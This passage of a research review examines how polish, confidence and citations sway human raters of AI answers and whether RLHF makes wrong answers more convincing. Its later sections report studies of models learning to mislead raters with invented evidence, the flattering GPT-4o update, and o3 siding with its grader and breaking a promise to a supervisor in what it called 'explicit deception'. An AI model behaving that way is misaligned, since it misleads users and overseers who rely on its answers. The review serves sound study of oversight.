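Nobody in the experiment used a model that followed the rule. If they had, they might have learned that its expressions of doubt were meaningful and relied on them more. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. The AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

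Matched wording did not help people answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, but a rater only has to decide whether to accept the answer.

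Confidence scores that better match an AI's accuracy can also improve people's decisions. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system that displayed confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated ones improved it by only 2%, with a confidence interval that included zero. People may have gained more here than on the exam questions because they could work through a logic puzzle themselves when they saw a low score.

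Fregosi and colleagues found that high confidence scores made people more likely to accept advice, even when it was wrong. When the scores were miscalibrated, low ones led people to reject advice that was right. Making a model sound less sure across the board would therefore lead people to accept less wrong advice but also to reject more right advice. Steyvers and colleagues tested phrases instead of scores, and the phrases moved people's confidence in the same direction.

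People also found the system more useful when its confidence was high, and when its confidence was well calibrated. A system could therefore get a higher usefulness rating for high confidence as well as for good calibration.

### Citations and votes

The evidence on citations comes from preference votes. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate section of the Arena site to collect over 12,000 votes comparing pairs of models that could search the web.

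The researchers estimated the effect of citations with the same regression that LMSYS uses for style control. An answer one unit ahead on a feature with a coefficient of 0.29 should win 57% of otherwise even contests. Dividing a small coefficient by four gives roughly how far the win rate moves from 50%, which here is about seven percentage points.

The citation feature, like length in style control, is a rescaled proportional difference, so one unit does not mean one citation. LMSYS doesn't say in its post how it rescales the difference, but the usual choice is to make one unit equal to one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between two answers.

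In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar analysis on a site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. The features may be scaled differently for the two sites, so the signs of the coefficients are safer to compare than their exact sizes.

| Feature | Search Arena | Chance of winning | SciArena | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 54% |
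| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) | 46% |

On Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones, and the number of contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes. Miroyan and colleagues found this by having an AI model split each answer in about 780 conversations into claims, read the page cited for each claim, and decide whether the page supported it.

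This suggests that many users don't open the links, or don't mind what they find there. Whether irrelevant citations fooled them is less clear. The "irrelevant" label covered some pages that were only loosely related to the claim, and some claims that went slightly beyond their source. A claim can also be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Answers with more cited claims also tend to be longer, which may have won them some votes.

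The sample is also small for such a comparison. With 780 votes, the margin of error on each coefficient is at least 0.14 if one unit is a standard deviation. The analysis could therefore miss a fair-sized user preference for supporting citations.

Length had less effect on votes when users wanted to look up a fact. Its coefficient was 0.156 for these questions, less than half the overall value. A long answer adds little for someone who only wants a date, so length may distort votes least on simple factual questions.

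The researchers who voted on SciArena, by contrast, seemed to tell good citations from bad ones. In a sample of 3,000 votes, supporting citations were associated with more votes, and irrelevant or contradicting citations with fewer. But Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, while Search Arena's analysis separated them. Contradicting citations alone could have produced the negative association, so researchers may be no stricter than other users about citations that are merely irrelevant.

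The sites differed in more than who voted. On SciArena, both models worked from the same 30 passages, and the site removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting before voters saw the answers. With less formatting to compare, voters may have paid more attention to the citations.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's votes. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.6 points.

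The negative effect of more citations applies mainly to answers that cite the same sources repeatedly, so it does not show that people dislike well-sourced answers. The researchers measured variety by how evenly an answer spread its citations over different sources, and held it constant when they estimated the effect of the number of citations. An answer that cites five papers once each has the same variety as one that cites them twice each, but half as many citations. Zhao and colleagues studied the same site without holding variety constant, which may be why they found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect.

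Hou and colleagues also controlled for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. Longer answers then had no significant advantage, but answers with more distinct content did. Some of the apparent preference for length on SciArena may therefore have been a preference for content.

The same pattern for citations appeared in ResearchQA, a much smaller collection of 169 comparisons by people who had PhDs or were studying for them. A greater variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and a greater number lowered it by 6.5, though the second effect was barely significant. However, greater length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points, so the SciArena result for length may not hold elsewhere.

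In ResearchQA, mismatched citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Citations were mismatched if a number in the text had no entry in the reference list, or if an entry had no matching number in the text. Raters can notice this without opening any sources, so the result shows that people penalise careless referencing, but not that they check whether a source supports a claim.

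### Belief, preference and cause

Only the experiments on explanations and confidence give causal evidence. Steyvers and colleagues controlled which version of an explanation each person saw and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations and more confident wording changed what people believed, though the added content may explain part of the effect of length. Fregosi and colleagues' experiment shows that confidence scores also affect decisions. Friedman and colleagues measured belief too, but their comparison of lengths is correlational because the questions differed.

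The citation results are correlations between citations and user preference, so they don't show that citations make false claims more believable. Users may vote for an answer with more links because they want something to read next, even if they don't trust it more. Models that search more thoroughly may also cite more pages and give better answers, in which case citations would correlate with votes without causing them.

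An experiment could separate these explanations by adding or removing an answer's citations and asking people whether its claims are true. Hou and colleagues ran a related experiment on four AI judges, which couldn't open the sources. They changed only one answer's reference list. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or scrambling the words in the titles, made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Wrong past years reduced the preference more than future years did, even though a future year is obviously impossible. The judges were sensitive to how the references looked, but people might respond differently.

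The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had little besides the explanation to judge by. They were told not to look up the answers to the trivia questions, and most lacked the knowledge to judge the exam questions. The results therefore show how much style can influence people who can't check an answer, and may overstate its effect on people who can.

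## Whether expertise, time and checking tools protect raters

If polish sways only people who can't check an answer, developers could largely solve the problem by hiring experts, allowing more time or supplying better tools. Some evidence suggests that expertise helps. Wu and Aji's more educated raters penalised major errors much more than the crowd did, and the researchers who voted on SciArena seemed to tell good citations from bad ones. But experts may be no better than anyone else at judging answers outside their subject.

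### Academics judging general questions

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), six researchers in communication technology tested chatbots. One ran the tests and hid the chatbots' names, three evaluated the answers, and two analysed the evaluations. The questions covered subjects such as the 2024 Olympics and refunds for delayed buses. In the last of three rounds, the researchers also asked about events and documents that didn't exist.

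The evaluators tended to judge credibility by the number of references, not by whether the references were real or relevant. They preferred dense answers and rarely objected to irrelevant detail. They also merged criteria that the form kept separate, for example by judging correctness by depth. One question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

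The study is qualitative and gives no error rate, and its three evaluators, all members of the research team, are too few to generalise from. The researchers didn't vary the style of the answers, so the link between density and satisfaction is the analysts' interpretation of scores and comments. The evaluators were academic researchers who knew the purpose of the experiment but still missed errors. They had no special knowledge of bus refunds, and a transport lawyer might have done better.

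### Doctors and wrong AI advice

Doctors judging medical advice are a fairer test, and in one large study their accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

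Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Raters, too, usually see the AI's answer first.

Other doctors did worse in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among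 those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

Everyone in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is, because incorrect AI recommendations pushed their accuracy below the baseline.

The study closest to a rating task is a 2025 one by Biro and colleagues. In it, 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range is the count of physicians for each error, the false-accept rate was 65%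 to 75%. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply.

These results show that doctors often accept wrong advice, but not that good writing is the reason. Radiologists have also accepted wrong advice that contained no prose. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system.

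| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In one simulation of breast imaging, experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave participants a reason to trust it. In another breast imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of deferring to the AI were about 90% lower at the higher level of training. That study had only 20 participants, all residents (doctors still in specialist training).

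Doctors may be better at rating an AI answer than at resisting its influence. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate biased AI answers neutrally or negatively, but their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after they read the answers. These estimates are extremely imprecise.

Experts can also like an answer's style without thinking it more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which 49 health professionals rated replies to patients from GPT-3.5 and from doctors. They rated the AI's replies as more readable and empathetic, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against a general halo effect, at least among professionals who rate each quality separately.

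Expert ratings are also limited because experts disagree about what counts as an error. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians' agreement on whether a clinical error was present was only 0.26, where 0 is chance level. Agreement is much closer in school mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a second person mark 50 students' answers with the same marking scheme. The two scores were identical for 82% of the answers and never differed by two points or more.

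Expertise should protect raters most where a subject has clear standards of correctness. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much AI safety research lacks such standards. For example, a reviewer may have to decide how far a test result applies to a more capable future model. They also expect AI-written research to contain mistakes unlike those people make, which experienced reviewers may not think to look for. The paper offers an argument rather than measurements, but it gives a reason not to assume that doctors' success with familiar errors will carry over to this kind of research.

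### Search results, verdicts and debate

Raters who aren't experts can look things up, and software can do some of the searching for them. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared several kinds of help. Skilled raters had already labelled 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users as accurate or inaccurate. Crowdworkers then judged the same sentences using their own web searches, and were right 75.1% of the time.

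An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed with it as its confidence.

The AI fact-checker did much worse when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. However, the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so that figure is probably a little high.

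They then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none of it. The table shows how three of the groups did on the 280 sentences.

| Help shown | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
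| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy of 60.5%.)

Only showing raters search results with selected quotations as evidence improved accuracy significantly over no help (*p* = .023). Search results alone left accuracy at 68.7%, so the quotations seem to have mattered most. Showing a verdict with a confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy, and raters did worse with it than with the evidence (*p* = .043).

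Raters shown a debate also did worse than those shown evidence (*p* = .003). They saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, and they were right 64.9% of the time. This was a weak version of debate. Jain and colleagues hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and many raters may have ignored the arguments because they had twice as much to read as any other group.

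### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means trusting an assistant when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured it by comparing people's accuracy with and without help on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right, but lowered it by about 16 points, to below chance, when the assistant was wrong. This happened even though raters saw several warnings that the output could be misleading.

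Evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from a web page quotation, raters can use the quotation to draw a different one. They seem less likely to draw a different conclusion once they have seen a verdict and a fluent argument for it.

The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the AI fact-checker is right. If the gains and losses in the table held for other sentences, showing its reasoning and verdicts would help more than showing evidence once it was right about 74% of the time. But when the fact-checker was confident about a sentence, it was more accurate alone than people were with its help, so there was little reason to involve them.

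The advantage of evidence is less certain than *p* = .023 suggests. One of the nine kinds of help could reach that level by chance, and evidence was not significantly better than most of the others.

### Practice, pay and time

Practice helped about as much as evidence did. In a later round, raters from the same pool who had done more fact-checking were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences without help, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer gave them a significant benefit, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than working alone (*p* = .004). (Some of the improvement may reflect who came back, since the two rounds didn't have identical participants.)

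The study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from combining the AI with evidence-assisted raters, but some of these raters had taken part in the earlier experiments. Practised raters with no assistance later reached 90.3% when combined with the AI in the same way, so practice may account for much of the gain.

Paying raters for accuracy helped little. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% right. These raters worked more slowly, but unaided accuracy on the hard sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. The bonus did seem to help unaided raters with the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without the bonus), but it didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's verdicts. Haste and lack of motivation therefore explain only part of the errors.

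### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

The DeepMind raters judged single sentences, which had little polish. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied features of the answer itself. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta, and the sensitivity (*d′*) that this implies.

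| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often seemed more plausible than the true ones. The differences between rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

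These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an AI's citations often aren't. The experiment therefore shows that good sources can help people reject false answers, but not that a long list of links will. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who did click were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't click, though people who click may be more careful anyway.

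People's ratings of Theta's justifications were a worse guide to whether it was right than their own answers were. When Theta explained its answer without citing sources, people rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Adding sources to a wrong answer with no explanation made people less likely to accept it. But it raised their rating of the justification from 2.81 to 3.90, so a developer who collected only the ratings would conclude that the answer had improved.

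People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Only three explanations had this flaw, and the researchers didn't plant it, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. If the effect is real, the remaining errors will be harder to catch when a model writes more coherently.

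### AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it can be as reliable as a person. DeepMind's fact-checker was more accurate overall than its human raters. In the primary care study, two OpenAI models agreed with physicians about clinical errors slightly more (0.28 and 0.31) than physicians agreed with each other.

But AI judges can also favour style. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) that judges' preferences did not correlate with separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and that the judges put style ahead of factuality. The models Cai and colleagues tested in 2026 still accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

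AI judges also have weaknesses that better control of style wouldn't fix. Mao and colleagues asked four models to mark mathematics answers using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The models' scores were at least two points off for 26% to 49% of students' answers and 13% to 43% of AI answers. The second human marker was never that far off, but checked only 50 students' answers. Rewriting the answers in a different style didn't close the gap between students' answers and AI's. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may well do better.

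Many developers now give judges a rubric, a checklist of the kind HealthBench uses. This should reduce the influence of style. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Sharma in which adding irrelevant text changed HealthBench scores far less than negating sentences did.

Rubrics can also miss errors their writers didn't anticipate. Farrow and colleagues compared 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers and calculated how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. With very specific rubrics, this rate was 0.79 for the hardest pairs. When they removed the criteria that checked particular facts, it fell to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%.

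They then planted a single error in each of many otherwise unchanged answers. In 80% of their assessments, clinicians who reviewed a sample thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the scores often stayed the same on all three medical benchmarks. In one example, an answer recommending a hundred times the safe dose got the same score as the original. Because the style was almost constant, differences in polish can't explain these ties.

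Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but someone has to think of those types in advance. Checking claims against retrieved sources caught some of the other errors. Both methods also flagged the original answers, so developers would still need a reliable way to tell which flags were correct.

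## Whether training on human ratings makes errors more convincing

When raters overlook an error in a finished model, they score it too high, but the model stays the same. During training, the developer changes the model to earn better ratings. This penalizes only the errors that raters catch, so the errors that remain after training could be the convincing ones. Hosking and colleagues noticed that one RLHF-trained model wrote more assertively than a competing model, but something other than RLHF could explain the difference.

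### Three rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters first compare or score a set of answers. The developer then trains a separate reward model to predict their judgments. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct. The human reward is whether a rater with limited time approves of it. The training reward is the reward model's prediction of that approval. Developers want correct answers, but they train on the reward model's predictions because they can collect only a limited number of human ratings.

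Reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, can add errors of their own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature stood out, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness, and asked three people which version of each answer was better. The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model and −0.12 with those of people.

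The reward models probably learned part of this from their training data. When only one of two answers in the data used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such rewards may therefore become more polished than raters want, but raters might notice this. A weakness that the reward model and the raters share is more dangerous because raters would be less likely to notice it.

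Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training amplifies a bias. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* by a factor that depends on its reward *r*:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π_base is the model before training, β is how strongly the developer optimizes for reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

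Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some question are confident and false, and the reward model scores them one point above the rest. Their share rises to 40% with β at 1 and to 65% with β at 2. If the reward model instead scores them one point below the rest, their share falls to 8% with β at 1. So raters can favour confident prose without training making such answers more common, as long as they penalise false answers by more than they reward the confidence.

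Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics covers any behaviour. In their experiments, the difference in reward between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell. They also describe the earlier evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy as mostly observational.

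According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF can turn a slight preference in the data for longer answers into a large one, and correcting one bias can redirect the training towards another. Answers also grow longer when developers train on rubrics. In one case the paper cites, criteria that rewarded answers for including something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers met more of them.

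### The experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. Each had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. In both tasks, people earned more money for correct verdicts.

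The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and once with one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

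| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-accept rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

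The reading figures also allow a rough estimate of how raters' sensitivity changed. If about half of the model's answers were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and error imply that raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 17 to 22 percentage points. Their acceptance of right answers fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward and rose by about 2 with the general one. By this estimate, raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

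Raters of the reading task used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The error rate also rose for at least 71% of raters in each of the three cases, which means the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from ten students (*p* = 0.049).

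Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for answers that were actually correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. The convincing errors therefore came from the flawed rewards and were not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

Training changed more than surface polish. On the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more relevant and its arguments more consistent. One rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had made up. On the programming task, the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters resorted to testing them, and the faulty programs passed the raters' tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of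 tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt, whose mistake was easier to find.

### What the models could see during training

The paper presents this as the outcome of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They were trying to build on the experiment and became suspicious when their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

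The cause was in the training code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. For about 86% to 88% of the questions, GPT-4o said it did not. The model being trained therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the best it could do was guess and argue well for its guess.

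The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it could hardly reward correctness and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues first reran the reading task with roughly the original general reward, and again the training reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story. Llama 2 can't take in such long texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the training reward rose too.

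This is strong evidence that the original result depended on the set-up, but it doesn't show that the missing text was the whole cause. In a further run, the critics kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the run didn't show reward hacking as the critics define it. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have removed some of the effect. The critics didn't test which, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

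They also ran no human study. A model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, and only human raters could show whether this one did. Nor did anyone measure how convincing the answers were in the repaired run, where 28% were still wrong.

Even in a bad case, though, the repair would probably have helped. Before training, about 51 in 100 answers were wrong. If raters accepted 46.7% of them, as they did in the original experiment, that makes about 24 false answers accepted. After training, 28 in 100 were wrong, and even at the higher rate of 70.2% raters would accept about 20. (This combines figures from two experiments with different models, so it is only an illustration.)

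The programming task has a milder version of this flaw. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so they haven't shown how much these limits mattered.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design, because realistic human evaluation also involves shortened texts and limited information. The first author added that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. The critics answer that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions these design choices.

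The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because real raters often can't read a long source, and a reward that ignores the source crudely imitates them. The reply is much weaker for the language model. A rater's lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that answers the question, and a developer who noticed this in a commercial system would fix it.

Even if the critique is right about what went wrong, people accepted many more wrong answers after the training than before. The model was trained to satisfy a judge who couldn't check the facts, and it learned arguments that also persuaded people who could, at least in principle, look at the passage. This matters wherever raters can't check the facts, as Bowkis and colleagues fear for some AI safety research.

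Ordinary training may not have this effect. When the model has what it needs to find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, a correct answer may earn reward more easily than a convincing wrong one. Wen and colleagues' models were also small and date from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, an increase of 48% from before RLHF. On one benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These findings don't establish that anyone believed more false claims as a result.

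### The flattering GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own plans or opinions, so they have more reason than annotators to enjoy being told they are right.

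In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains on many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

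Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The same weakness affected both training and testing. If users' approval helps to train a model, their approval of the finished model is poor evidence that the training went well. Checking the training requires other evidence, which in this case was the experts' vague unease.

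The episode is weaker evidence about truthfulness. OpenAI published no figures on whether the updated model made more false claims or whether users believed them. It also changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone is unknown. Flattery that endorses a bad plan also isn't surface polish. OpenAI's account does show that a large developer's ordinary training went wrong partly because it rewarded what people like, even though it also rewarded correctness.

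### Training that teaches models to please their grader

A model could learn a particular habit that raters like, such as sounding sure, without representing raters at all. It could also learn to infer what its grader wants and produce that. This second behavior would be harder to correct because the model could adapt to each new grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used versions of the model from four stages of a single training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

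The researchers changed what each copy of the model believed about its grader by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite style. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the leadership. The documents included a conflicting preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

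Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at learning from documents.

The researchers then applied the same method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

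| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so its dishonesty didn't come from believing that the grader rewards finishing the task. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the dishonesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

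This research used automated graders, so it doesn't show that models learn to please human raters. Højmark and colleagues also point out that they studied one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Safety training might have reduced the effect, and the method took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. The method did pass a check on another model, gpt-oss-120b. A version that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted by an average of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original.

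If models treat human raters in the same way, a model that is honest only because the rater rewards honesty will give the same answers as one that would be honest anyway, as long as the first believes the rater is checking. A rater who sees only those answers can't tell the two models apart, even with better fact-checking.

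## Hiding and ordering what the rater sees

Training on human ratings can teach a model to exploit whatever sways raters, so one remedy is to hide those cues from them. Forensic laboratories do this with contextual information, either by having a case manager withhold it from examiners or by showing it to them late, a method called sequential unmasking. But information that sways people may also help them, so an examiner or rater who sees less may judge worse.

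### Case managers and sequential unmasking

A project summary from NCJRS, a US government reference service on criminal justice, lists case managers and sequential unmasking as separate approaches, but a laboratory can use both.

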